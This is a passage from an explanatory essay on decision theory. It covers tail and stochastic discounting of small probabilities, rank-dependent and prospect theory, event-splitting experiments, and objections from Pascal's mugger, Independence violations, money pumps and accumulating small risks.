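Tail discounting sets r to 0 for probabilities up to t and to 1 for probabilities from 1 − t upward, with a straight line in between. In the four-state pair, r(0.51) = 0.48/0.94 and r(0.01) = r(0.02) = 0, which gives 5.11 for both prospects without any cutting or rescaling. The flat stretch near 0 removes the best outcomes, and the one near 1 removes the worst by treating any level the agent is almost certain to reach as fully certain.

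Stochastic discounting applies a second function of the same kind to losses, using the probability of an outcome at least that bad. The jump in the asbestos case is this function's jump from 0 to t at the threshold.

### Why Buchak wants r to increase

Buchak requires r to be continuous and strictly increasing, so that a higher probability always has a higher weight. Easwaran explains that, on Buchak's view, decision theory describes how to choose means to one's ends, and any possibility of a better outcome is some reason to prefer an option. The strength of that reason need not be proportional to the probability, but it can't be zero. If r is flat over some stretch, an outcome that falls within the stretch has no weight. Improving only that outcome then doesn't change the prospect's value, which violates dominance.

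The flat stretch also keeps discounting from being reckless. Under rank-dependent utility, a chance p of a prize worth u, and otherwise nothing, has a value of r(p) · u. If r(p) is positive and utilities have no upper limit, a large enough prize will outweigh any given sure thing. With r(p) = p², a one-in-a-trillion chance gets a weight of only 1 in 10²⁴, but the agent will still give up 100 happy years for it if the prize is more than 10²⁶ happy years. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that even extreme risk aversion of Buchak's kind doesn't explain timidity. It seems that r must either be flat somewhere, so that some improvements count for nothing, or increase everywhere, so that a large enough prize makes the agent reckless.

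They escape it by making the weight in the tails *infinitesimal*, meaning greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive fraction. Number systems with such quantities exist; the hyperreal and surreal numbers are examples. If ι is an infinitesimal, let

- r(p) = pι for p up to t,
- r(p) = 1 − (1 − p)ι for p from 1 − t upward, and
- r(p) rise in a straight line in between.

This function increases everywhere. In the four-state pair, the layer from $10 to $100 has a weight of 0.01ι in A and 0.02ι in B, and the layer below it counts equally for both. B is therefore ahead by 90 × 0.01ι = 0.9ι and wins without a separate tie-breaking rule. But a finite prize multiplied by an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal, so a prize whose total probability is below t can't outweigh any difference in the middle of the distribution.

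Because tail discounting has this form, it satisfies the most important axioms of Buchak's theory, and Beckstead and Thomas note that a tail discounter can use some of the arguments for that theory. One of those axioms is that people should ignore whatever two options have in common, but only when the states have the same order from worst to best under both options.

It is less clear how much of Buchak's reason survives in this version. Any possible improvement now counts for something, but an improvement in the tails affects the choice only when the middles of the two distributions tie exactly. If A paid $10.01 instead of $10, its value would rise from 5.106 to 5.111, and the agent would choose it even if B's prize of $100 became a trillion dollars. Exact ties are rare in real decisions, so an infinitesimal reason will almost never affect what anyone does. A discounter would say this is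 the right result. Buchak herself has mentioned, without endorsing it, the option of giving the extreme prizes in the St Petersburg game no weight. According to Beckstead and Thomas, she also sometimes requires r only to be "non-decreasing", which allows it to be flat in places, though her formal theory keeps the stricter requirement.

Easwaran instead gets a similar structure by giving some positions infinite weight and the others ordinary weight. With r(p) = tan(πp), for instance, the median outcome, halfway along the line from worst to best, gets infinite weight. The agent prefers the prospect with the better median and, if the medians are equal, compares the rest. Tail discounting comes close to this when the threshold is just under 1/2, because the two cuts then leave only a small part of the distribution around the median. Easwaran argues that a rule can give absolute priority to one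 part of the distribution and still respect stochastic dominance, provided that the other parts keep some weight.

### The same defect in prospect theory

Economists and psychologists ran into the problem decades before philosophers took up discounting, while trying to describe how people choose rather than how they should. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, which gave each outcome a weight that depended on its own probability. The theory gave small probabilities more weight than expected utility does, because people often treat them as larger than they are.

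Separate weights of this kind can't add up properly when outcomes are split, for the reason given earlier, and they can lead an agent to prefer a dominated option. As an exaggerated example, let the weight of a probability be its square root. A sure 100 has a weight of 1 and is worth 100. Another option pays 97, 98, 99 or 100, each with probability 1/4. Each prize has a weight of 1/2, so the option is worth (97 + 98 + 99 + 100)/2 = 197. The agent would choose it over the sure 100, even though it never pays more and usually pays less.

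The 1979 theory partly avoided this with an editing stage, in which people first combine identical outcomes and discard options they can see are dominated. But this stage is a fix added to the formula, much as Monton adds a dominance principle to discounting. Combining outcomes also doesn't help here, because the four prizes are all different.

The economist John Quiggin changed the formula itself in 1982, by applying the weights to cumulative probabilities. With the same square-root function, every outcome of the second option is at least 97, so the first 97 units count in full. The next three units have probabilities of 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The option is worth

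97 + √(3/4) + √(1/2) + √(1/4) ≈ 99.07,

which is less than 100, as it should be. Quiggin called the theory "anticipated utility", and Easwaran notes that it is formally identical to Buchak's, though Quiggin's purpose was descriptive.

According to Wakker and Tversky, several authors then saw that the basic ideas of prospect theory were compatible with this cumulative formula. Tversky and Kahneman adopted it in *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), replacing their theory's separate weights with cumulative ones, which let it handle any number of outcomes. They also used different weighting functions for gains and losses. Stochastic discounting has the same design, with one function for outcomes above zero and another for outcomes below it.

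The 1979 version of prospect theory gave small probabilities too much weight, so splitting an outcome into less likely pieces increased its total weight. Naive discounting has the opposite problem. It ignores probabilities below a cutoff, so splitting an outcome finely enough removes it from the calculation. Using cumulative probabilities instead of the separate probability of each outcome fixes both problems.

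### Splitting in experiments

Experimenters found indirectly that splitting also affects people's actual choices. Some theories, such as regret theory, predict that people care about how the results of two options line up state by state. Early experiments seemed to confirm this, but changing how results line up often also changes how many states an outcome occupies. The economists Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden tested the two influences separately in *Testing for juxtaposition and event splitting effects* (1993) and found that the earlier results were largely due to splitting. An outcome counted for more when it appeared in more states, even if its total probability was the same. Humphrey confirmed the result in *Regret Aversion or Event-Splitting Effects* (1995), with a further experiment in which people had either complete or incomplete information.

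The same confusion has since arisen with a newer theory, salience theory, which holds that people pay most attention to the states in which two options differ strikingly. Loewenfeld and Zheng (2024) found in *Salience or event-splitting* that recent evidence for one of its central predictions was also largely due to splitting, and that no consistent effect remained when they controlled for it.

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum worked out how to use splitting to make people choose a dominated option. One example begins with a lottery of 20 tickets, 18 that pay £96 and two that pay £12. Raising one of the £12 tickets to £14 makes the lottery better, while lowering one of the £96 tickets to £90 instead makes it worse. Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum (2025), in *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training*, offered people a choice between the better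 and worse versions. The table lists both ticket by ticket.

| | 17 tickets | 1 ticket | 1 ticket | 1 ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better lottery | £96 | £96 | £14 | £12 |
| Worse lottery | £96 | £90 | £12 | £12 |

Among people who saw the lotteries in this form, only 18 percent chose the worse one. Among others, who saw them with equal prizes merged, 68 percent did. In the merged form, the better lottery had 18 tickets for £96, one for £14 and one for £12, and the worse had 17 for £96, one for £90 and two for £12. The worse lottery therefore listed two large prizes and one small one, while the better listed one large prize and two small ones. This fits Birnbaum's view that people give weight to each line of the description, so that two lines together get more weight than one line with the same total probability.

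The study was partly a test of a disagreement among its authors, some of whom expected that training would largely remove the mistake. The training required participants to switch between the merged and split displays at least six times, comparing the lotteries ticket by ticket. In the first experiment, which had 1,072 participants after exclusions, the share of trained participants choosing the worse lottery fell by 11 percentage points. A second experiment with 1,998 people included a control group who waited for 20 seconds instead. Their rate of mistakes went from 65 to 66 percent, while the rate in a matching group with training fell from 70 to 59 percent.

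People also were not knowingly choosing the worse lottery for some other reason. One group also had to say which lottery was more likely to bring a better result, and nearly everyone in it who chose the worse lottery said that the worse one was. Another group could say that they were indifferent, and only 17 of 401 did so before training.

The most recent replication measures how the effect grows with the number of pieces. Guhling and Römeis (2026), in *Event-Splitting in Choice under Risk*, gave each of 400 people 24 choices between two options, with events shown as columns whose widths matched their probabilities. They split the column in which the safer option did better and counted how many people chose that option. The split column was the first in one set of choices and the last in another.

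| Column split | Not split | Once | Twice | Three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 57.3% | 72.5% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Last | 50.8% | 72.5% | 79.0% | 82.3% |

Across the whole experiment, a first split raised the share choosing the safer option by about 19.5 percentage points. A second split added less, and a third added little. Moving split-off pieces to the far right of the display weakened the effect by roughly 9 points, and one split with no pieces moved had about the same effect as three splits with two of the pieces moved.

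These results count against cumulative prospect theory as a description of behaviour, because the theory predicts that splitting makes no difference. Splitting also weakens the theory's explanation of the Allais paradox, in which many people choose a certain prize over a slightly risky but larger one, then favour the riskier option after the experimenter reduces both chances of winning by the same amount. In Weber's *The effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox* (2007), this switch disappeared when the outcomes were split.

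The experiments do not count against cumulative weights as advice. Few of the people who picked the lottery with the £90 ticket would defend the choice once they understood it, and they had not decided that small probabilities should count for more. The experiments do weaken the argument for discounting that appeals to what people ordinarily do. Someone who ignores a remote danger when a form lists it on one line may start to worry about it when the form divides it among three, which is the reverse of what naive discounting recommends.

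## Which redescriptions leave tail discounting unchanged

Tail discounting removes a probability of t from each end of a prospect and averages the rest. It uses only the probability that the prospect reaches each level of value. As Tarsney (2023) points out in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, its verdicts therefore don't depend on how people divide up states and outcomes. But many redescriptions also change the values, for example by replacing an uncertain result with its average or by counting gains and losses instead of totals, and these changes can reverse the verdict.

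### Splitting outcomes and changing them slightly

As before, the outcomes are laid out from worst to best along a line of length 1, and q(z) is the utility at point z. More exactly, q(z) is the lowest utility u for which the probability of getting u or worse is at least z. Splitting an outcome into pieces of equal utility doesn't change the probability of getting u or worse for any u, so it doesn't change q or the average of q between the two cuts. It also doesn't change the tie-breaker, full expected utility.

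The pieces don't have to be exactly equal in value. Suppose someone redescribes a prospect X as X′, and no possibility changes in utility by more than d. Then the tail-discounted value, TD, changes by at most d. The proof needs two facts:

- Raising utilities never lowers TD. If Y is at least as good as X in every state, Y is no more likely than X to bring u or worse, for any u. So Y's utility is at least as high as X's at every point on the line, and its average between the cuts is at least as high too.
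- Adding a constant c to every utility adds c to TD, because the order of the outcomes and the position of the cuts stay the same.

In every state, X′ is at least as good as X with d subtracted, and no better than X with d added. Therefore

TD(X) − d = TD(X − d) ≤ TD(X′) ≤ TD(X + d) = TD(X) + d.

Under tail discounting with a threshold of 0.01, a 0.5 chance of exactly 100 is worth 50. Replacing that prize with 100 different prizes between 100.01 and 101 changes no utility by more than 1, so the new value must lie between 49 and 51. It is about 50.25.

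The ranking of two options can still change if their values are within 2d of each other, but this is also true of expected utility and seems harmless. Stochastic discounting is just as stable, because its value never falls when utilities rise, and adding d to every utility raises its value by at most d. These two properties are enough for the proof.

### Counting a ticket as an outcome

Merging outcomes of unequal value is more likely to change what tail discounting recommends. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and an agent can choose between 100 units of utility for certain and a 0.5 chance of a lottery ticket. The ticket pays 1,000,000 units with probability 0.001 and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is 1,000.

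| How the agent describes the option | Expected utility | Tail discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 chance of a ticket worth 1,000 | 500 | 500 |
| 0.0005 chance of 1,000,000 | 500 | 0 |

If the ticket counts as an outcome, the agent cuts 0.001 from its probability, and the option is worth 0.499 × 1,000/0.998 = 500. If the ticket's payoffs count as the outcomes instead, the million falls entirely within the discounted upper tail, and the option is worth nothing. The agent therefore prefers the option to the sure 100 under the first description, but prefers the sure 100 under the second. The option's expected utility is 500 under both.

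The same thing happens with dangers. For example, an agent has a 0.5 chance of exposure to a hazard, and exposure brings a 1/1,000 chance of losing 1,000,000. The agent will pay 100 to avoid the hazard if "exposure" is listed as an outcome worth −1,000, but not if the actual harm is listed instead.

Tail discounting rejects expected utility, so we could instead value the ticket by its own tail-discounted value. This removes the mismatch in this example, but not in general. Here the ticket's chance of paying is exactly the threshold, so the ticket is worth 0 and the two descriptions agree. If the ticket pays with probability 0.0015, however, its discounted value is 0.0005 × 1,000,000/0.998, or about 501. A 0.5 chance of the ticket is then worth about 250, which beats the sure 100. When the same option is described by its final payoffs, the chance of the million is 0.00075, which is below the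 threshold, so the option is again worth 0.

Thoma and Weisberg's *Risk writ large* (2017) gives a similar example for Buchak's risk-weighted theory, of which tail discounting is an extreme form. A gamble pays 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the risk function is r(p) = p², so the gamble is worth 4/9 + 1/9 = 5/9. Merging the two lower outcomes into a single outcome worth 1/4 (the risk-weighted value of an even chance of 0 or 1) lowers the gamble's value to 4/9.

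Merging outcomes doesn't change the value under tail discounting if every merged outcome is strictly better than everything in the lower tail and strictly worse than everything in the upper tail, where the tails include any outcome that straddles a cut. The tails then stay the same, and the middle keeps the same total. The ticket doesn't meet this condition because its jackpot is in the upper tail.

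### How far to follow an outcome

According to Thoma and Weisberg, Buchak's answer is to apply the theory only to final outcomes, described so fully that learning more about the world wouldn't change how much the agent values them. This works better for tail discounting than for naive discounting, where enough detail pushes every outcome's probability below the threshold. A tail discounter can add detail indefinitely and still get an answer. By the stability result, they can also stop once no further detail could change any utility by more than d, because the value is then correct to within d.

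But few outcomes are final in this sense. Someone who wins a million dollars may fall ill, or lose the money in a lawsuit. Thoma and Weisberg show how this matters using a choice from the Allais paradox between a sure $1 million and a gamble that gives $5 million with probability 0.10, $1 million with probability 0.89 and nothing with probability 0.01. With utilities of 2, 1 and 0 and the risk function p², the sure million is worth 1 and the gamble 0.9901. They then replace each prize with a bell curve around its utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2, to represent everything else that might happen in the winner's life. The sure million is now worth about 0.887 and the gamble about 0.900, so a theory meant to make sense of preferring the sure million recommends the gamble.

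The philosopher Edward McClennen replies that agents have to stop somewhere, and may treat whatever lies beyond the horizon they set as a closed box. Thoma and Weisberg object that this makes the advice depend on framing. The interest rate on a million dollars may lie beyond the horizon in one choice and matter a great deal in the next.

They add that someone who must use a simplified model would do better to maximize expected utility in it. This gives the same answer as maximizing expected utility in the full model, which under plausible assumptions is close to the answer Buchak's theory gives in the full model. A tail discounter can't rely on this shortcut, because in the ticket case expected utility gives 500 under both descriptions, while tail discounting on the final payoffs gives 0. Anyone who plans a few steps ahead and then uses an estimated value, as many computer planners do, may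 therefore hide in that estimate the long shots that tail discounting would ignore.

### Total wealth or gains and losses

When we follow outcomes to the end, we also have to decide whether to count everything the agent will have or only what the choice changes. Of the two versions of stochastic discounting that Kosonen describes, the *absolutist* version measures final levels of utility from an objective neutral point, while the *baseline* version measures gains and losses from the status quo.

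In Kosonen's example, the threshold is 0.02 and utility equals money. Option A loses $1,000 with probability 0.01 and otherwise gains $10. Option B gains $1 for certain. If the agent has no other money, both versions ignore the loss and value A at 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, so A beats B.

Now suppose the agent already has $2,000. The baseline version still recommends A, because the gains and losses are the same. Under the absolutist version, A leaves the agent with at least $1,000 for certain and with $2,010 with probability 0.99, so it is worth

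1,000 + 0.99 × 1,010 = 1,999.9.

B leaves the agent with $2,001, so B is better. The small chance of loss now counts in full, because an agent who loses $1,000 still ends up with a positive amount, and the agent is certain to end up with at least that amount. Kosonen notes that learning that the past was better than expected could have the same effect for someone who counts the value of the whole world.

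Tail discounting doesn't have this problem. It removes the $1,000 loss whether or not the agent has the $2,000, and it prefers A by $9 in both cases. This follows from the proof above, since money the agent is certain to have adds the same constant to every outcome. The argument doesn't apply when the agent is unsure what they already have.

### The mugger returns

Under tail discounting with Monton's threshold, Pascal should keep his wallet, because the mugger's reward of 1,000 quadrillion happy days has a probability of only 1 in 10 quadrillion. But suppose Pascal also believes that he has an even chance, unrelated to the mugger, of going to Heaven, and that Heaven is worth 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Paying then raises his chance of getting at least that many happy days from 0.5 to 0.5 plus 1 in 20 quadrillion. This increase falls in the middle of the distribution rather than the upper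 tail, so it counts in full and is worth 50 happy days. The wallet is worth only one happy day, so Pascal should now pay.

Kosonen concludes that, under both tail discounting and absolutist stochastic discounting, Pascal should resist the mugger only if he has almost no chance of getting such a vast reward elsewhere.

Tarsney argues that most real decisions resemble Pascal's second situation more than his first. A voter's candidate usually has a middling chance of winning, and one vote changes that chance very slightly. Efforts to prevent human extinction likewise make a small difference to a probability that isn't itself small. In an example adapted from Tarsney, the agent starts with a 0.499999 chance of a million and can improve that prospect in one of two ways.

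| | Probability 0.499999 | Probability 0.500001 |
|---|---|---|
| Add 1 whatever happens | 1,000,001 | 1 |
| Move the million to the likelier state | 0 | 1,000,000 |

With a threshold of 0.001, tail discounting favours moving the million, by about 1.004 units. Expected utility favours it by exactly 1. The margin is slightly larger under tail discounting because rescaling magnifies differences in the middle of the distribution. Yet if the agent started with nothing and had to choose between a sure 1 and a 2-in-a-million chance of winning a million, tail discounting would favour the sure 1.

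Tail discounting also changes the advice to the donor who could either save two lives through a malaria charity or lower a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe by 1 in 10 billion. State discounting with Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 ignored this reduction. Under tail discounting, in a simple model where the future either goes well or ends in catastrophe, only a tenth of the catastrophe's probability falls in the lower tail. The reduction therefore counts in full, at about 1,200 lives, so the donor should give to AI safety.

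### Measuring from the status quo

Someone who finds these verdicts too close to those of expected utility can measure gains and losses instead. Kosonen describes a baseline version of tail discounting that calculates how much better or worse an option makes things in each state, orders these differences from the greatest loss to the greatest gain, and removes both ends. Pascal's chance of Heaven then makes no difference. If he pays the mugger, he loses one happy day in almost every state, and the vast gain falls in the tail that is removed, so he does not pay. For this kind of reason, Kosonen thinks that baseline stochastic discounting captures the motivation for discounting better than the absolutist version does.

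This means giving up stochastic dominance. Suppose the world will be worth a random number from 1 to 100 if the agent does nothing, and the threshold is 0.02. The agent can move every value along by one place for a fee of 0.5.

| Number drawn | 1 | 2 | … | 99 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 2 | … | 99 | 100 |
| Shift, before the fee | 2 | 3 | … | 100 | 1 |

Before the fee, both options give each value from 1 to 100 with the same probability. After the fee, doing nothing stochastically dominates shifting. But shifting brings a gain of 0.5 in 99 states and a large loss in only one. Both baseline versions ignore that loss, so they value shifting at about 0.5 and rank it above doing nothing. Ordinary tail discounting uses the total outcomes and ranks shifting below doing nothing.

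Comparing options in pairs doesn't help, because the rankings would form a cycle. A hundred such shifts, each with its own fee, would return the values to their original order, but with each one 50 lower. A pairwise version would rank each new arrangement above the one before it, yet rank the original above the last.

Tarsney proves that anyone who *always* prefers a large enough sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability faces a similar cycle. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely states, each worth 1,001. At each step, the agent gains 1 in every state but loses 1,001 in one state that has not yet had a loss. Someone who ignores shifts of 1/1,000 will accept every step. After 1,000 steps, each state is worth 1,000, which is worse than at the start. The argument assumes only that preferences contain no cycles, that a better sure outcome is preferable to a worse one, and that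 any outcome could be at least a little better.

An agent who uses tail discounting with a threshold of 0.001 avoids the cycle by accepting the first step and refusing the second. After one step, the damaged state lies entirely in the lower tail, and the prospect is worth 1,002. After two steps, one of the two damaged states remains in the middle, and the value falls to just under 1,002. The agent treats two nearly identical trades differently because a bad outcome is already possible when the second is offered.

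Tarsney also describes *quantile discounting*, under which an agent would accept both trades. It lines up the outcomes of each of two prospects from worst to best and ignores the places where one prospect is ahead if their total probability is small enough. An agent following this rule always resists small shifts, but has cyclic preferences. The cycles may be very long, with at least 10¹⁵ steps for a threshold of 1 in 10¹⁵, and Tarsney doesn't rule out tolerating them. Tarsney favours letting agents have no preference between a sure improvement and a small shift. They could then accept 999 of the steps above and refuse the last, because their earlier choices would commit them to refusing it.

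### Lives in distant galaxies

Beckstead and Thomas find it strange that the value of an option should depend on places the agent can't affect. Their argument is about timid theories in general, but a numerical example shows how it applies to tail discounting. Suppose the threshold is 0.001 and value is the number of happy lives. In another galaxy, 1,000 people will exist with probability 0.001, whatever the agent does. The agent can try to create 1,000 lives nearby, which will succeed only in some of the states where the distant people don't exist, with a total probability of one in a million. Or the agent can try to create a billion lives, which will succeed in exactly the states where the distant people exist.

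| | Probability 0.001 | Probability 0.000001 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant lives | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total if the agent tries for 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Total if the agent tries for a billion | 1,000,001,000 | 0 | 0 |

Trying for a billion offers a million times more new lives than trying for 1,000, with a thousand times the probability. If the distant galaxy were empty, both attempts would fall in the tail, and the agent would use the tie-breaker and try for a billion. With the distant lives included, the chance of at least 1,000 lives is 0.001001 if the agent tries for 1,000. That is just above the threshold, so trying for 1,000 is worth about a thousandth of a life. Trying for a billion is worth nothing, however many lives it might create, so the agent tries for 1,000.

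If the distant lives were certain to exist, they would add the same amount to every total and so would not affect how options compare. A tail discounter could try to exclude distant value, but Beckstead and Thomas reply that distance only makes the problem vivid, since unaffected lives nearby would have the same effect. They also don't accept considering only the difference one makes, because of the problems that Greaves and colleagues found with that approach.

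### How far unaffected value can be ignored

This objection relies on *separability*, the principle that if X is better than Y, then X together with any unaffected prospect is better than Y together with the same prospect. Russell (2021) shows in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that separability must have exceptions if value is the number of happy lives and has no upper limit.

The proof uses a St Petersburg game W that gives 2, 4, 8 and so on happy lives. Toss one extra coin. If it lands heads, a second prospect X gives one life, and if it lands tails, X gives twice the result of W minus one. A third prospect, Y, does the reverse. X and Y each give 1, 3, 7 and so on lives with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so W is better than either by stochastic dominance. By separability, two copies of W should then be better than X and Y together. But however the extra coin lands, X and Y add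 up to

1 + (2W − 1) = 2W,

which is exactly what two copies of W give.

Russell concludes that our intuitions about distant value, though strong, are "not to be trusted". This weakens the case against tail discounting, which gives up separability and keeps stochastic dominance. Beckstead and Thomas had already allowed that modest violations of separability may be acceptable. They object only to dramatic ones, like preferring the attempt to create 1,000 lives. Russell also notes that separability is consistent with stochastic dominance if it covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes, and the galaxy argument needs only this restricted version. But it is hard to see why unaffected value should become relevant as soon as it has infinitely many possible outcomes.

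In *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson instead restricts the principle to unaffected value that is probabilistically independent of the options. This excludes both Russell's proof and the galaxy example, where the distant lives exist in exactly the states in which one of the attempts succeeds. The principle still applies to Pascal's case, because his chance of Heaven is independent of the mugger.

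Wilkinson's defence of the restricted principle makes Pascal's position look worse. Under tail discounting, Pascal should keep his wallet if he learns that he is going to Heaven, because the mugger's reward would again be an extreme result. He should also keep it if he learns that he isn't. He should hand it over only because he doesn't know. Either answer would leave him with the same two options, with a constant added to every outcome. Wilkinson argues that if every possible answer to a question leaves the same pair of options in this sense, and the same option is always better, then that option is also better before the question is answered. A tail discounter has to reply that uncertainty about Heaven changes which outcomes count as extreme, and so changes the choice itself.

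Accepting Wilkinson's principle also has a serious drawback. Together with stochastic dominance, it implies almost all the verdicts of expected value theory, including the reckless ones. Wilkinson admits that this permits hardly any risk aversion.

The proof also creates a practical problem for tail discounters who reject the principle but count the total value of the world. Suppose an agent must choose between a sure gain of v and a long shot that offers a prize larger than v/ε with probability ε. If the agent's uncertainty about the rest of the world is independent of the choice and follows a suitable distribution with a scale of at least v/ε, the long shot is better by stochastic dominance. Tail discounting with its tie-breaker respects stochastic dominance, so it must recommend the long shot. For the mugger's offer, v/ε is 10 quadrillion happy days, or about 3,400 years of happy life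 for 8 billion people. Pascal would rarely be that uncertain about the rest of the value at stake if he cared only about himself, but he easily could be if he cared about the whole future of humanity.

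## Mixed prospects, repeated choices and many agents

Tail discounting gives a prospect the same value however finely its outcomes are divided. But it can recommend either accepting or rejecting the same gamble, depending on whether the agent considers it alone, as a stage of a longer gamble, or as one of many like it. The threshold applies to the probabilities within a single decision, so the agent needs to know what counts as a single decision.

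### How mixing reverses a preference

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about mixing two prospects with a third is the axiom of *Independence*. Let XpZ be a prospect that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise. As Kosonen states the axiom, if X is better than Y, then XpZ is better than YpZ for every p above 0. Expected utility theory satisfies it because

EU(XpZ) = p · EU(X) + (1 − p) · EU(Z).

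The last term is the same for both mixtures, so the better of X and Y always makes the better mixture.

Kosonen's counterexample for tail discounting has a threshold of 0.01 and three prospects, with utility equal to money:

- A gives nothing for certain.
- B gives an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000.
- C gives $1 for certain.

A is clearly better than B, and tail discounting ranks them that way, with a value of 0 for A and about −500,000 for B. In a mixed prospect, the agent has a 0.98 chance of C and otherwise gets A or B.

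| | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.01 | Probability 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A mixed with C | $0 | $0 | $1 |
| B mixed with C | −$1,000,000 | $1 | $1 |

For the mixture with A, the agent cuts 0.01 from each end, which leaves a probability of 0.01 for nothing and 0.97 for the dollar, so the value is 0.97/0.98 ≈ 0.99. For the mixture with B, the lower cut removes the whole loss and only the dollar remains, so the value is exactly 1. The agent now prefers the mixture with B, and would do so even if the loss were a trillion dollars. The expected utilities are 0.98 with A and −9,999.01 with B.

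The order still reverses if B brings the loss with probability 0.99 rather than 0.5 and the chance of getting A or B is 0.0101, because the total probability of the loss is then 0.009999. Stochastic discounting has the same problem. With a threshold of 0.02, it values the original mixtures at 0.98 and 0.99.

Kosonen attributes the reversal to mixing, which multiplies every probability by p and can therefore push an outcome below any threshold. The problem also arises for gains, and for all the discounting rules described so far. Suppose the threshold is 0.01 and the agent prefers a 0.1 chance of 10,000 to a sure 100. If the agent has only a 0.05 chance of facing that choice, and otherwise gets nothing, the options become a 0.005 chance of 10,000 and a 0.05 chance of 100. The agent now ignores the larger prize and prefers the smaller one.

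### Paying for what one could have kept

A *money pump* is a set of trades that leads someone to pay for something they could have kept for free. Kosonen adapts one from Gustafsson that works on anyone who violates Independence in this way. The agent begins with the mixture of B and C, and an event with probability 0.02 determines which of the two the agent gets.

1. Before anyone knows whether the event will occur, an exploiter offers to replace the mixture with an identical one, minus half a cent.
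2. If the agent refuses and the event does not occur, the agent receives C and the trading ends.
3. If the agent refuses and the event occurs, the agent holds B, and the exploiter offers to exchange it for A at no charge.

A sensible agent works backwards from the last offer. At step 3 they would accept A, since getting nothing is better than an even chance of losing a million. Refusing at step 1 therefore leads to the mixture of A and C, worth 0.99. Accepting leads to the mixture of B and C minus half a cent, worth 0.995, so the agent pays. Yet the agent could have refused both offers, kept the original mixture and been half a cent richer whatever happened. If all the amounts were a thousand times larger, the exploiter could charge $5.

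An agent can avoid this by choosing *myopically*, without thinking about later offers. A myopic agent refuses to pay the half-cent and later swaps B for A. But this policy fails if the exploiter arranges the trades differently. Suppose the agent starts with a 0.005 chance of 10,000, which it values at nothing. It will pay 1 to exchange this for a 0.05 chance of 100. If it wins the 100, it will swap that for a 0.1 chance of 10,000. Overall, it has paid 1 for the same prospect it started with.

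A myopic discounter can also take a long shot one stage at a time. In another of Kosonen's cases, the threshold is just below 0.01, and the agent can risk one cent on a 0.01 chance of $10. If they win, they can risk the $10 on a 0.01 chance of $10,000, and if they win again, they can risk the $10,000 on a 0.01 chance of $10 million. They accept each gamble because 0.01 is above the threshold. But their initial chance of winning the $10 million is one in a million, which they would have ignored in a single gamble.

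A more promising defence is *resolute choice*, which means making a plan at the start and sticking to it unless something unexpected happens. The resolute discounter plans to refuse both of the exploiter's offers, and so keeps the mixture of B and C without paying. But if the event occurs, the plan requires them to keep B, an even chance of gaining $1 or losing $1,000,000, when they could instead neither gain nor lose anything. Kosonen thinks no reasonable view recommends this. A defender can answer that the point of resoluteness is to make choices that would look unreasonable outside the plan. Kosonen replies that no plan could excuse this choice, since the loss can be made arbitrarily large and almost certain.

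Kosonen adds that the problem does not depend on being resolute. Any tail discounter who could lock in B at the start would do so, even though they would lose nothing by waiting to see whether the event occurs. Kosonen concedes that a discounter may call this objection question-begging, because locking in B is the same as preferring one mixture to the other. The discounter has a point, because every decision to ignore a risk has this form. For example, someone who ignores a 1 in 20,000 chance of a fire and sells their fire extinguisher for a dollar has also locked in a terrible choice for the day a fire breaks out. In the money pump, however, the agent also knows they would want to reverse the decision and pays to make that impossible.

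Kosonen also considers rules that forbid particular plans. An agent could refuse to pay for a plan they could keep for free. That stops the original pump, but an exploiter can start the agent with a different prospect and offer the mixture they want at two prices. The cheaper version comes with a later offer that the agent knows they will accept, so they buy the more expensive version to avoid that offer. Forbidding every plan that costs more than an otherwise identical one prevents this too, but the agent then ends up with a plan they like less than the forbidden ones. The exploiter can also get around the rule by changing a probability very slightly, so that the two plans are no longer identical.

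### When small risks add up

Suppose a decorator with a threshold of 1 in 15,000 is about to drill one hole in each of 1,000 houses. Each hole has an independent 1 in 20,000 chance of releasing asbestos. A safe hole is worth 1 and a release is worth −100,000, so a hole has an expected utility of about −4. The decorator ignores the danger each time, values every hole at 1, and drills them all. The probability of at least one release is

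1 − (1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percent. If the decorator treats the whole job as one prospect, tail discounting values it at about −4,000, almost the same as its expected utility. Even two holes are too many. Together they have a 1 in 10,000 chance of a release, and tail discounting values the pair at about −1.3, although it values each hole at 1.

According to Kosonen, Yoaav Isaacs (2016) raised a problem for discounters about choices made over time. Nicholas Smith (2016) and Monton (2019) replied that a person must judge relevantly similar choices together. If the total probability of the bad event across those choices reaches the threshold, the person should not ignore it in any of them. On this view, the decorator takes the danger into account at every house and drills no holes.

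This sounds sensible, but it requires a way to decide which choices belong together. One difficulty is that when the decorator reaches the last house, the other 999 risks are in the past. If only future risks count, the last hole is as acceptable as it would be if it were the only one. If past risks count too, the decorator has to refuse it because of those earlier risks, even though none of them led to an accident.

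Tail discounting has a related problem if the decorator applies it to the series as a whole. The best plan is then to drill exactly one hole, since drilling one is worth 1, drilling none is worth 0, and drilling two or more has a negative value. But if the decorator drills that hole safely and recalculates for the remaining houses, the best plan is again to drill exactly one more, and this repeats until they have drilled all 1,000. Kosonen notes that Nicholas Smith and Monton assume that rational people can commit to future choices. Someone who can't will not benefit much from judging the choices together.

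It is also unclear how alike risks must be to count together. The decorator also climbs a ladder in each house. If falling off a ladder and releasing asbestos count as different kinds of event, someone could face 1,000 different hazards once each and ignore them all, despite the same 4.9 percent chance of disaster. The problem of dividing outcomes then recurs for choices. But if all the small risks in a lifetime count together, few are small enough to ignore. To keep the total for 1,000 equal risks below 1 in 15,000, each must be below about 1 in 15 million. In effect, the threshold then varies with the number of other choices, and Cibinel argues that context-dependent thresholds bring back either fanatical verdicts or cycles.

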